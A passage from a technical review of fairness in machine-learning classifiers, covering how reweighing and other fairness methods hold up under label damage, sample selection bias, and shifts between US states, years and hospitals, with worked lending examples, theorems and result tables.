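The experiments covered all 100 combinations of ten values for each keeping probability, from 0.1 to 1, plus ten levels of label flipping, from 0 to 0.9. Each setting was run five times and always tested on the original, unaltered test data. Dropping positives at random is a prevalence shift, which would not change a fixed classifier's equalized odds gap. Because the test data never changed, the effects in these experiments come from retraining.

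The threshold calculation shows why reweighing should help. The table applies it to the worked example, giving the true chance of repaying that a person needs to be accepted after the lender trains on data with some of B's positives missing. As before, the model uses group membership and estimates probabilities accurately.

| Share of B's positives kept | B, no reweighing | B, with reweighing | A, with reweighing |
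|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 32% | 62% |
| Half | 67% | 35% | 65% |
| A tenth | 91% | 37% | 68% |

Without reweighing, the threshold for A stays at 50% while the threshold for B rises steeply. Reweighing gives both groups the same prevalence in the weighted data no matter how many positives are missing, so the thresholds barely move.

Sharma and colleagues tested nine fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank marketing dataset and a synthetic dataset. Most of the methods were built on a simple classifier, either logistic regression or a linear support vector machine. They mainly measured the error rate and the equalized odds gap, which averages the differences in true and false positive rates.

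Many of the methods became much less fair as the damage increased. The worst was prejudice remover, which adds a penalty for unfairness during training. On COMPAS its results fell outside the limits of the plots, and it also did badly on demographic parity, the criterion it implicitly targets. Three methods stayed stable across the datasets:

- reweighing
- adaptive reweighing, in which the weights change repeatedly during training in response to the unfairness that remains
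- exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of classifiers under changing fairness penalties and chooses among them at random for each decision

A version of exponentiated gradient that returns a single classifier was very unstable, so Sharma and colleagues suggested that randomness might help.

A stable gap changes little, but it can still be large. Ordinary reweighing had larger equalized odds gaps than the other two stable methods. Equalized odds post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's decisions, also had a stable gap except on German Credit.

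Plain logistic regression trained on the undamaged data was often both more accurate and fairer than fairness methods trained on damaged data. Some fairness methods did worse than logistic regression even when both were trained on undamaged data. Logistic regression was also fairly stable when trained on damaged data. These results support improving the data before choosing a fairness method, although a lender that has only biased records can't do that immediately. The undamaged data is the original benchmark, whose labels may also be biased.

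### The stability theorem

Sharma and colleagues back up the result for reweighing with a theorem. Let $D$ be the original population and $D_β$ the population after someone removes all but a share β of one group's positives, or of its negatives. Let $L(f)$ be classifier $f$'s loss and $L'(f)$ its loss with reweighing weights. Let α be the share of people in the smallest combination of group and label divided by the share in the largest. Then for every classifier,

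$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4}\,E_D[L(f)] \;\le\; E_{D_β}[L'(f)] \;\le\; \frac{4}{\alpha}\,E_D[L(f)].$$

The limits don't depend on β, so they hold even under extreme removal, but they are very wide. In the worked example, α is 120/360, or one third, so the reweighted loss can be anywhere from 1/36 to 12 times the true loss. Calculating the four weighted shares directly gives a much narrower range of 0.68 to 1.63 times the true loss when only a tenth of B's positives are left.

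A second theorem shows that, apart from a sampling term, the classifier that reweighing produces has a loss on the original population of at most $16/\alpha^3$ times the lowest possible loss. This factor is 432 in the worked example. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so in that example the bound on them is uninformative unless the best possible classifier errs on fewer than about 0.23% of people. Even with four equally large combinations, the factor is 16.

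The sampling term is proportional to $1/β$. If a tenth of B's positives remain, 12 people represent all the group's positives, each with a weight of about 10, so the classifier depends heavily on which 12 remain.

Both theorems bound the loss, but the average loss can be low even when a model makes many errors in a small group. Sharma and colleagues suggest using a loss that includes a fairness constraint, but the theorems don't bound the fairness gap for ordinary reweighing. The theorems also assume that removal leaves the features of each group's positives and negatives unchanged. Random removal satisfies this assumption, but flipping labels doesn't, because some of the recorded negatives then have the features of positives. The evidence for stability under label flipping is therefore only experimental.

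### When the missing people are different

In real data, people are rarely missing at random. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, study training data in which the chance of being included depends on a person's features and group. A classifier that meets a fairness constraint on such a sample may violate it in the population. Their correction gives each record the weight

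$$\frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x, a)},$$

where $s=1$ means that the person is in the sample, $x$ stands for their features and $a$ for their group. People of a kind that the sample under-represents count for more, both in the loss and in the fairness constraint.

In the earlier example of homeowners and renters, suppose 80% of group B's population are renters, but a lender has records of every homeowner and only a quarter of the renters. Half of B's sample are then homeowners. The classifier accepts 50% of that sample, the same rate as in group A, but it would accept only 38% of B's population.

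The correction weights B's homeowners by 0.4 and its renters by 1.6, so the algorithm would detect the violation during training and could search for a different rule. Reweighing would not help, because it gives all of B's positive examples one weight and all its negative examples another, regardless of homeownership.

The correction requires knowing or estimating each person's chance of selection. Du and Wu estimate it by comparing the training sample with unlabelled records from the population. Without such records, they cluster similar training records, assume that the members of each cluster share one selection probability within some range, and train against the worst case. They assume that selection doesn't depend on the label among people with the same features and group. That assumption would fail if people who expected to default avoided applying.

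### Constraints that hold only in training

A retrained classifier can also be less fair on new records from the same population than on its training data, because it may have overfitted the fairness constraint. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* proposes limiting this by splitting the training data in two, using one half to set the model's parameters and the other to set how strongly to penalise violations of each constraint. Because there are only a few penalties to set, the second step can overfit only slightly, however complex the model is.

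The table compares this approach with using all the training records for both purposes. A violation is the amount by which a model exceeds the permitted limit, so a negative value means the model stays within the limit. The results are averages over 100 runs.

| | Adult | COMPAS | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test violation, no constraint | 0.075 | 0.046 | 0.300 |
| Training violation, same records for both | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
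| Test violation, same records for both | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Test violation, separate records | 0.005 | 0.004 | −0.008 |
| Test error, same records for both | 15.6% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Test error, separate records | 16.9% | 37.8% | 19.9% |

On COMPAS, the constraint required each group's true positive rate to be at most 5 percentage points above the overall rate. A neural network trained without the constraint exceeded this limit by 0.4 points on the training records, so adding the constraint changed little. On the test records, the violation was ten times as large. Using separate records for the model and the constraint almost removed it but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, probably partly because the model was fit to half as much data. On a fourth dataset, about matching business listings, the split barely changed the test violation.

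Reweighting methods can overfit in a similar way. In *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured differences in true positive rates between groups for six methods, on both training and test records. Two of the methods, FairBatch and label bias correction, did well on the training records but lost part of that advantage on the test records. Label bias correction is the adaptive reweighing that Sharma and colleagues found stable. The two findings are compatible because Sharma and colleagues compared test results after different kinds of damage, whereas Hu and colleagues compared training results with test results.

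Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to people whose scores lie close to the decision boundary. They argue that giving everyone in a subgroup the same weight leaves many people near the boundary, where slight differences between the training and test data can move them to the other side. Their method gives these people extra weight, and it had the smallest difference between training and test results of the six methods.

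### Recent tests of reweighting and resampling

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of training weights for random forests on 11 datasets: equal weights, Kamiran and Calders's weights, and weights found by a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with random weights for each combination of group and label, keeps those that give the best trade-offs between fairness and predictive performance, and recombines them over 50 generations.

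Over all the datasets combined, Kamiran and Calders's weights gave no significantly better trade-off between fairness and performance than equal weights. This is consistent with the simulations in which reweighing halved the parity gap, because a method can reduce the gap but lower performance enough that the overall trade-off is no better.

The evolved weights did better mainly when Saini and colleagues combined accuracy with demographic parity, beating equal weights on all 11 datasets and Kamiran and Calders's weights on ten. The evolved weights beat equal weights on only two datasets when the researchers instead combined accuracy with a measure of differences in missed positives.

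The comparison somewhat favours the evolved weights. In each run, the genetic algorithm tried up to 1,000 sets of weights, while each of the other methods trained 1,000 forests that differed only in their random seeds. Saini and colleagues scored each method by the best trade-offs among its models on the test set, which favours methods whose models vary more. A lender has to choose one model before seeing the test results, so it should expect a smaller benefit.

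Adding more people from a poorly served group is no more dependable. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) reports on intensive care models trained on 1,000 records from the source used for testing and 1,000 from another source. The change in a subgroup's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with the change in the model's performance on that subgroup. One possible reason is that adding patients from another source changes more than the demographic mix of the data.

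*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) describes a growing number of studies in which balancing the training data failed to improve fairness or made it worse. In one case, a model's performance on medical images of women stayed the same, and sometimes fell, as the share of such images in the training data rose.

The result can also depend on how the analyst defines the groups to balance. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested resampling with different groupings on images of digits, chest X-rays, photographs of celebrities and online comments. Compared with ordinary training, some groupings improved fairness, while others lowered accuracy for the worst-served group and widened the gap between the worst- and best-served groups. Each result averages only three training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. An analyst who plans to rebalance by sex, for example,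 should also try finer groups, and compare each group's error rates before and after rebalancing on test data that keep the original group proportions.

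## Checking fairness on another state, year or hospital

In the tests so far, researchers decided which records to drop or reweight. When a lender uses its model in another state, group sizes, incomes and repayment can all change at once, by amounts nobody chose. Measuring the same classifier on a second real population shows whether a fairness result still holds after that kind of change.

### Moving a model between US states and years

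The Adult dataset covers a single year and isn't divided by state, so it can't be used to test whether a model that is fair in one state or year is also fair in another. Folktables, a set of prediction tasks built from the American Community Survey and released in 2021, made this test easy because it covers every state and several years.

In *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 2016 data and tested them on 2018 data. They then trained others on data from Michigan and tested them on data from California. The table gives the demographic parity gap between men and women in the new population, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

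| Training method | Income, 2016 to 2018 | Income, Michigan to California | Employment, 2016 to 2018 | Employment, Michigan to California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.26 | 5.22 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| Penalty on the parity gap | 2.09 | 2.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial | 2.41 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| Consistency | 2.81 | 5.06 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

The penalty narrowed the gap in all four tests. Adversarial training trains a second network to predict a person's sex from the model's output, and trains the model to make that prediction fail. This method gave by far the smallest income gap in California, but in 2018 its employment gap was slightly larger than that of ordinary training. The consistency method, which aims to make predictions equally stable in both groups, barely narrowed the income gap in California. A method's ranking under one shift therefore only weakly predicts its ranking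 under another. Some reductions in the gap also came with larger losses in accuracy. For employment in California, the penalty narrowed the gap by 0.3 points but lowered accuracy by 3.7.

Jiang and colleagues do not give the gaps in Michigan or in 2016, so the table can't show how much fairness the models lost by moving. They do derive a bound that shows what to record. If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the changes in the two groups' acceptance rates, then

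$$\mathrm{gap}_{new} \le \mathrm{gap}_{old} + |\Delta_A| + |\Delta_B|.$$

The bound can be very loose, because equal changes in both groups' acceptance rates cancel. Suppose higher incomes in the new state raise men's acceptance rate from 40% to 50% and women's from 35% to 45%. The gap stays at 5 points, but the bound is 25 points.

Taturyan and colleagues tested Californian models in 11 other states and found that constrained classifiers accepted a smaller share of people in states with more White residents. Changing group sizes alone can shift the overall acceptance rate by at most the demographic parity gap, so a larger shift means that the people within each group also differ between states.

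*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) ran a similar test on public health insurance coverage. It trained models on Californian data and tested each on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California, repeating this 100 times. Three established fairness methods gave nearly the same results as an ordinary support vector machine in every state, on measures that compare true positive rates between the sexes. Only the paper's own method did clearly better. Coverage rates were already close across groups, so the established methods may have had little to correct.

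A change of place may matter more than a change of time. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses a model trained on 2014 data from California. For each state, a second model is trained to distinguish the 2018 data from the original data, based on how much each feature contributed to the first model's predictions. California's 2018 data was the closest match, and Puerto Rico's stood out as different. The comparison doesn't measure fairness, but it needs no labels, so a lender could use it to decide where to collect labels first.

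Moving a model to a new population can also make it fairer. In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues studied mobile-phone loans in East Africa, using data modelled on a lender's records. They compared approval rates across four groups defined by age and sex. The largest gap between groups was 14.5 percentage points for a model trained in the country where it was used, and 8.1 for one brought in from another country, even though outcomes in the data differed more between groups in that other country. In their other example, on US medical spending, they trained a model on people with below-median incomes and applied it to everyone else. Its largest gap was 30.2 points, compared with 27.7 for a model trained on the higher-income people.

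### Moving a model between clinics

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) examined two medical models whose fairness did not carry over to new settings, and tested which parts of the data had changed.

The first model suggests skin conditions from photographs and was trained on 12,024 cases from a telemedicine service in two US states. A prediction counted as correct if the true condition was among the model's top three. On US test cases, accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the larger gap, because even a group of 128 people, the number of women aged 65 or over in the Colombian data, would have a standard error of about 3.5 points at an accuracy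 of 80%.

The Colombian patients were older than the US patients, with a median age of 44 compared to 40. After accounting for age and sex, 3 of the 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency between the two datasets. Among women over 65, for instance, the US cases included more eczema and psoriasis. The images also differed among patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. Older women with one common type of skin growth had a median of three photographs per case in the US data and five in the Colombian data.

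Having more older patients can't by itself change the accuracy within an age group. That accuracy can change if the mix of conditions does, because some conditions are harder to recognise than others. But correcting for prevalence alone, as TAP-GPPS does, doesn't account for the change in the images.

The second model predicts whether an intensive care patient will stay more than three days, using data from the first 24 hours. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients from the general units of a Boston hospital and tested it on patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but people aged 45 to 64 went from being among the groups with the lowest accuracy in the general units to being among those with the highest in the cardiac units. The gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7.

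Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's outputs to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units. This cut the equalized odds gap almost to zero and the accuracy gap to 0.8 points in those units. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. The reversal for 45-to-64-year-olds suggests that the gaps grew because a correction that compensates a group where the model underserves it will overshoot where the model already favours it. Similarly, adjusting for demographic parity removed the demographic parity gap in the general units but slightly increased it in the cardiac units.

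Another remedy is to use only features for which theory predicts that fairness will carry over. In the intensive care case, that would have left no features. The patients' ages, sex ratio, other illnesses and treatments all differed between the two kinds of unit. Schrouff and colleagues name the reason for admission, which was not an input to the model, as a main cause of all these differences.

In the intensive care case, moving a model to another unit in the same hospital was enough to change which patients it served badly, so newer fairness results from one site may not hold elsewhere. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports a model that passed its fairness thresholds for all 16 subgroups, using data from a single academic centre in Boston.

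### Refitting the correction in each place

An organisation can repeat the whole procedure on local data instead of moving a finished model. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) did this for a system that predicts income and then makes decisions under a fairness constraint. In California, 34.4% of the original income disparity remained under the constraint. When the same procedure was run from scratch on Texan data, 35.7% remained, although incomes and prediction errors differed between the states. This similarity is encouraging evidence about the procedure, but it doesn't show how the Californian model would perform in Texas.

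A wider comparison, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), found much less consistency. It applied one correction in eight evaluations, setting separate decision thresholds for each group without changing the trained model. Each evaluation trained and tested models on the same dataset, so the results again concern the procedure rather than how one trained model performs on other datasets. The table gives the equalized odds gap before and after the correction.

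| Data and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.701 → 0.654 | 0.686 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| American Community Survey income, race | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.732 → 0.836 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Law School, race | 0.543 → 0.060 | not tested | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Law School again, race not a model input | 0.543 → 0.061 | 0.524 → 0.472 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
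| Consumer loans, income band | 0.038 → 0.047 | not tested | 0.053 → 0.049 |
| Farm loans, business type | 0.005 → 0.047 | not tested | 0.073 → 0.177 |
| Medical survey, race | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.053 → 0.071 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| Student maths grades, sex | 0.204 → 0.188 | 0.263 → 0.180 | 0.314 → 0.114 |

The correction narrowed the gap for 12 of the 14 models whose gap started above 0.2, but for only 3 of the 7 whose gap started below 0.1. Five of the 12 successes come from the same Law School data. A separate correction for demographic parity showed a similar pattern, helping 9 of the 14 models with starting gaps above 0.2 and harming 3 of the 4 with gaps below 0.05.

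The results were worst for farm loans. Before the correction, gradient boosting predicted default for about 2% of borrowers of every business type, so any gap between types was small. Afterwards it predicted default for 16% to 19% of them, although only 5% of borrowers in the data defaulted. The correction also chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters as a whole the same importance as everyone else, so some of the increase may come from that objective rather than the fairness constraint. Narla did not test the objective on its own, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

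Some of the apparent failures came from how the study measured fairness. It used the gap between the most and least favoured groups, however small, and the COMPAS test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Leaving out groups of that size reduces the starting gap for gradient boosting from 1.000 to 0.296. The demographic parity correction seemed to help only two of the six models on COMPAS and the American Community Survey, but when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the correction helped all six.

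Random forests had a different problem because they fit their training records almost perfectly, and thresholds chosen on those records worked poorly for new people. On the student data, the demographic parity correction raised the forest's gap from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the thresholds on held-out records, the gap was 0.007. Narla reports this check only for demographic parity, but three of the six cases in which the equalized odds gap grew also involved random forests.

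### Separating a change of weights from a change in the labels

When a fixed classifier has a larger gap between groups in a new population, the remedy depends on the cause. If only the mix of people has changed, the old labels are still informative, so a lender can reweight them. If people with the same features now repay at different rates, the lender needs new labels. The lender can estimate how much each cause contributes if it has some labelled records from both populations.

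1. Combine the old and new records, and train a model to estimate the probability $s$ that a record with given features and group membership comes from the new population.
2. Give each old record a weight proportional to $s/(1-s)$. This is large for kinds of people who are more common in the new population. Coston and colleagues estimate their weights in this way, using logistic regression.
3. Check that the weighted old data match the new data on each feature, within each group.
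4. Recalculate the gap on the old data with these weights, keeping the classifier's decisions and the old labels.

Call the result $\mathrm{gap}_w$. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{new} - \mathrm{gap}_{old} = (\mathrm{gap}_w - \mathrm{gap}_{old}) + (\mathrm{gap}_{new} - \mathrm{gap}_w).$$

The first part comes from the mix of people, and the second is whatever reweighting fails to reproduce.

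In the earlier example, group B goes from 50% to 80% renters. Reweighting the old data gives B a true positive rate of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 0.08, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 in group A. The lender could check B's rates by following up 1,000 people from its new population, including 560 renters whom the classifier would reject. Based on the old labels, we would expect 160 of those renters to repay. If 260 repay instead, B's true positive rate is 340/600, or 0.57, and its false positive rate is 40/400, or 0.10.

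| Gap between A and B | Old data | Old data, reweighted | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Acceptance rate | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The mix of people accounts for about half of the gap in true positive rates. For false positive rates, reweighting overshoots, because the change in repayment partly offsets the change in the mix. Reporting the contribution of each change with its sign is therefore better than giving a single percentage of the gap explained.

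Reweighting reproduces the whole gap in acceptance rates even though repayment changed. This always happens when the weights match every feature the classifier uses, because its decisions depend only on those features, not on labels. A lender that runs the test only on demographic parity could not tell from the result whether its labels are out of date.

Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. The usual approximation for the effective number of records is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. In the example, B's 1,000 old records have relative weights of 0.4 and 1.6, so they give an estimate about as precise as 735 equally weighted records would.

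Schrouff and colleagues use weights to test one link in the data at a time. To find out whether skin conditions differed for reasons other than age and sex, they weighted both datasets so that every combination of age and sex counted equally, then compared how common each condition was. They estimated the weights on one part of the data and made the comparison on another, and they recommend using the larger part for the weights. Because a few extreme weights could hide real differences, they also capped the weights at 10, a limit they call arbitrary.

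In the intensive care data, this test detected no change in the length of stay among patients with similar demographics, illnesses and treatments. Schrouff and colleagues caution that such a result does not prove that nothing changed. One of their examples compares 55 patients from the general units with only 16 from the cardiac units. The test also compares averages, so it would miss a change that left the average the same.

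### What reweighting cannot reproduce

The unexplained part of a gap can come from a change in how labels depend on features, an unrecorded difference between the populations, such as the reason for admission, or a change in how data are recorded. For example, patients' sex was mainly recorded by clinicians in the US skin data, while Colombian patients reported their own.

Reweighting also fails for people who are absent from the old data, such as renters in group B if the lender has never had any. In the test, such people have an $s$ close to 1. Any old records that resemble them get huge weights, and there may be no such records. Capping the weights keeps the estimate stable, but the weighted data then no longer match the new population.

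These people can be numerous. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divided the patients at five external hospitals into those who resembled a model's development data and those who did not. The model performed markedly worse on the dissimilar patients at every hospital, and they made up a substantial share of patients at three of the five. Ordinary external validation averages over both kinds of patient, so it would not have revealed the difference.

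A lender can at least calculate how much the people missing from its old data could matter. Suppose a share $m$ of group B's positives in the new population have no counterpart in the old data, and reweighting gives a true positive rate of $r$ for the rest. The group's true positive rate must then lie between $(1-m)r$ and $(1-m)r + m$. With $m = 0.3$ and $r = 0.8$, the range is 0.56 to 0.86. If group A's rate is 0.80, group B's could be anywhere from 24 points lower to 6 points higher, and the lender can't narrow that range using the old labels. It should therefore collect new labels first from the kinds of people missing from its old data.

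## Choosing a method that keeps fairness over a range of distributions

A lender can't collect labels from people it hasn't reached yet, but it can choose a method that keeps the fairness gap small over a set of distributions, in the hope that the set includes the new population. One method allows any reweighting of the training records, while others allow only changes in group sizes or small changes in people's features. A guarantee doesn't apply to a population outside its set, so the lender should decide which changes it expects before comparing methods.

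### A game between a learner and an adversary

Mandal and colleagues try to train a classifier that is fair under every possible set of sample weights and as accurate as possible under the worst of them. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of all weights that sum to 1, and let $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{W}}$ be the classifiers whose gap is at most τ under all of them. The aim is to solve

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{W}}} \; \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; \sum_i w_i\, \ell(h(x_i), y_i),$$

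where $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong prediction.

Mandal and colleagues treat finding a classifier that stays fair over a range of distributions as a game. A learner picks a classifier, an adversary picks weights that make it as inaccurate as possible, and the learner picks a new classifier in response. After many rounds, the final classifier chooses at random among all the classifiers the learner picked. They prove that its worst-case loss approaches the lowest achievable, apart from any error in the learner's step.

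One of the paper's reviewers questioned this theorem because it assumes a convex loss, although the paper defines the loss only for yes/no decisions. The objection matters little because the expected loss of a lottery is an average of its classifiers' losses, and the proof never uses convexity.

The learner's step is harder, because each new classifier has to be fair under infinitely many sets of weights. A second game, played inside the first, handles this:

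1. The learner proposes a classifier.
2. The adversary looks for the weights that produce the largest gap. It solves the linear program described earlier, without the weight bound, for each pair of groups and each point on a grid of possible group totals, and keeps the worst result.
3. If that gap exceeds the tolerance, the adversary adds a penalty. Accepting people in the favoured group now costs the learner more, in proportion to their weights, and accepting people in the other group costs less.
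4. The learner minimises the prediction loss plus all the penalties so far. This is an ordinary classification problem in which mistakes on some records cost more than on others.
5. They repeat this for a set number of rounds, and the result is again a lottery over the learner's classifiers.

The grid's points are spaced by a constant ratio, so for a fixed number of groups, the number of linear programs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of records.

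In the running example, suppose the learner starts with the classifier that accepts half of each group. The adversary can put all of group A's weight on accepted people and all of group B's on rejected people, which makes the gap in acceptance rates 1. The penalties then push the learner to accept fewer of those people in A and more of those in B. As the adversary keeps changing the weights in response, the lottery moves towards giving everyone a similar chance of acceptance.

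### What the theorem promises

Mandal and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds proportional to $n/τ^2$, the lottery's gap is at most 2τ under all weights. Taken literally, this is extremely demanding, because at a tolerance τ of 0.05, the chance of acceptance could differ by at most 0.10 between anyone in A and anyone in B.

If the groups are equally large and half of each is positive, even a learner given every true label could reach at most 55% accuracy. It could reach 55%, for instance, by accepting positives with probability 0.55 and negatives with probability 0.45.

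The theorem also states that the loss is close to the lowest achievable under the fairness constraint. The proof doesn't establish this, because with its chosen settings the error terms in the loss bound add up to about twice the largest possible loss. A finer grid and a number of rounds proportional to $n/τ^4$ would fix the proof.

The experiments are far from either version. Mandal and colleagues ran the inner game for five rounds for demographic parity and ten for equalized odds. For the 1,280 COMPAS records they used for training, the proof's settings require more than 18 million rounds at a tolerance of 0.05. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the experiments. In these, they limited each record's weight, and the gap grew more slowly than under other methods on most datasets.

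### The price in accuracy

Mandal and colleagues report that accuracy on the ordinary test data fell by at most 5 to 10 percentage points. A drop of that size can remove most of a classifier's advantage over guessing. The COMPAS classifiers in the earlier experiment on overfitted constraints were right about 65% of the time, so losing 10 points would take them two thirds of the way down to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The drop is also consistent with another reviewer's remark, mentioned earlier, that accuracy on Adult and COMPAS was close to that of always predicting the more common label.

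A better algorithm could avoid only part of this loss of accuracy. Suppose a lender wants the parity gap to stay within 0.05 whenever weights stay within ε = 0.2 and group sizes are fixed. The closed form for the worst-case gap implies that a yes/no classifier that accepts both groups at the same rate must accept at most 12.5% or at least 87.5% of each. If half the applicants have positive labels, the classifier's accuracy can't exceed 62.5%, and randomizing its decisions doesn't raise that limit.

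Knowing more about the new population can remove the conflict. If the lender is confident that prevalence will stay at 50% in both groups, it can constrain the weights to keep it there. An error-free classifier would then have a gap of zero under every permitted reweighting, because its acceptance rate in each group always equals the prevalence. A lender that can rule out some changes should do so before it gives up accuracy to guard against them.

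The resulting model is also randomized, so two identical applicants can receive different decisions. A lender would have to decide whether it could justify that to the rejected applicant.

### Mixing classifiers trained for different group sizes

The method of Taturyan and colleagues, STABLE, covers a much narrower set, in which only the sizes of the groups change. It combines many simple classifiers:

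1. Draw 30 possible values for one group's share of the population.
2. For each value, reweight the training records to match it and train a logistic regression.
3. Add a classifier that accepts everyone and one that rejects everyone. In most settings, also add 20 logistic regressions trained after flipping some of the labels in one group.
4. Choose how much each classifier contributes to the final one. The mixture should have a low average loss and keep the overall acceptance rate close to a target $t$ as group sizes change.

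Taturyan and colleagues set the target from the average prediction of an ordinary classifier. The overall acceptance rate $AR(q)$ is a straight line in the group's share $q$, with a slope the size of the parity gap, so its average squared distance from the target splits into two parts:

$$E_q\big[(AR(q)-t)^2\big] = \mathrm{gap}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q) + \big(E_q[AR(q)]-t\big)^2.$$

STABLE limits the sum of two terms to $b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$, where $b$ is the largest gap the lender will allow. The first term is the variance of the overall acceptance rate as group sizes change, and the second measures how far the average rate is from the target.

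In practice, the method checks the acceptance rate at 60 values of $q$ and limits the length of the vector of these rates' deviations from $t$. Minimising a linear function under this limit is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves reliably.

The earlier classifier accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other. If $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.98, its standard deviation is 0.28, so the overall acceptance rate typically differs from a target of 60% by 11 percentage points. With $b = 0.05$, the limit is 1.4 points, so this classifier fails. A classifier that accepts exactly 58% of both groups has perfect parity but would also fail, because it is 2 points below the target.

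A fixed classifier's parity gap doesn't change when only group sizes change, whichever method produced the classifier. Like any fairness method, STABLE has to achieve a small gap in the first place. Its additional guarantee concerns the overall acceptance rate, which could help a lender with a fixed amount to lend but doesn't make the gap any more robust.

Taturyan and colleagues prove bounds on both the gap and the acceptance rate. If sampling error is negligible and $b = 0.05$, the gap is at most 0.05 and the overall acceptance rate stays within 4 percentage points of the target for every share from 0.02 to 0.98. The proof assumes that the records used to check acceptance rates are separate from those used for training, but the published algorithm uses the same records for both. With logistic regression and plenty of data, this reuse should matter little, but a more flexible model would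 need separate records.

The guarantee also applies to a classifier that accepts applicants at random, where a score of 0.7 gives a 70% chance of acceptance. A lender that instead accepts everyone who scores above 0.5 is using a different classifier.

### STABLE in 11 other states

In the largest test, Taturyan and colleagues trained classifiers on American Community Survey income data from 80,000 Californians and evaluated them in 11 other states, with a gap limit of 0.01 for each fairness method. The table gives the results for demographic parity, averaged over five runs. The last column is the distance between the target and the overall acceptance rate in the worst state.

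| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 75.1% | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| Constrained training | 76.0% | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Post-processing | 75.3% | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 0.052 | 0.015 |

STABLE stayed closest to the target and lost no accuracy. Its parity gap was less than half that of ordinary training, though the gap for post-processing was slightly smaller. None of the three fairness methods came near the limit of 0.01. With 80,000 training records, sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large excess, so people within the same group probably also differed between states.

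When Taturyan and colleagues constrained true positive rates instead, STABLE had a gap of 0.022, compared with 0.036 for constrained training and 0.057 for post-processing. It also had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than those two methods on COMPAS, but on Adult it lost more accuracy than they did when the parity limit was strict.

The results on Adult also showed why the method needs classifiers trained on flipped labels. Changing group sizes in training was not enough by itself to produce a fairer model, and the reweighted classifiers all had similar gaps. Without the flipped-label classifiers, STABLE could reach a small gap only by giving a lot of weight to the two constant classifiers, and accuracy collapsed.

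STABLE took about four minutes to train on the survey data, compared with two for constrained training and eight seconds for post-processing.

### Which shifts STABLE leaves out

For demographic parity, the method assumes that the joint distribution of features and labels within each group stays the same, which excludes prevalence shifts and within-group mix shifts. If a STABLE classifier had the same true and false positive rates as the classifier in the running example, a fall in group B's prevalence from 0.5 to 0.3 would create a demographic parity gap of 0.12. The version for true positive rates allows prevalence to change only if the distribution of features among each group's positives stays the same, and such changes never affect a fixed classifier's true positive rates.

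Taturyan and colleagues defend the narrow set by comparing it with a ball of distributions under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For two equally large groups, the ball needs a radius of 0.37 to include every group share from 10% to 90%. They argue that a ball this large also allows changes in features and labels that are unrelated to group sizes.

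In the running example, a ball of radius 0.37 contains every dataset made by deleting up to 31% of the records. One of these datasets leaves out all 500 rejected people in A and 116 accepted people in B, which gives a gap of 0.57. A guarantee over the whole ball would have to cover that dataset too, even if the lender expected only the group sizes to change.

### Moving people across the decision boundary

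Reweighting can't represent a kind of person who is missing from the data. The Wasserstein ball used by Ehyaei and colleagues includes distributions that contain such people, provided that they resemble someone already in the data. Their method audits a finished classifier, although a developer could also use the worst-case fairness gap as a constraint during training.

In the version they tested, a distribution lies within distance δ of the data if changing people's features can produce it with an average squared change of at most δ². The audit finds the largest gap that such changes can cause.

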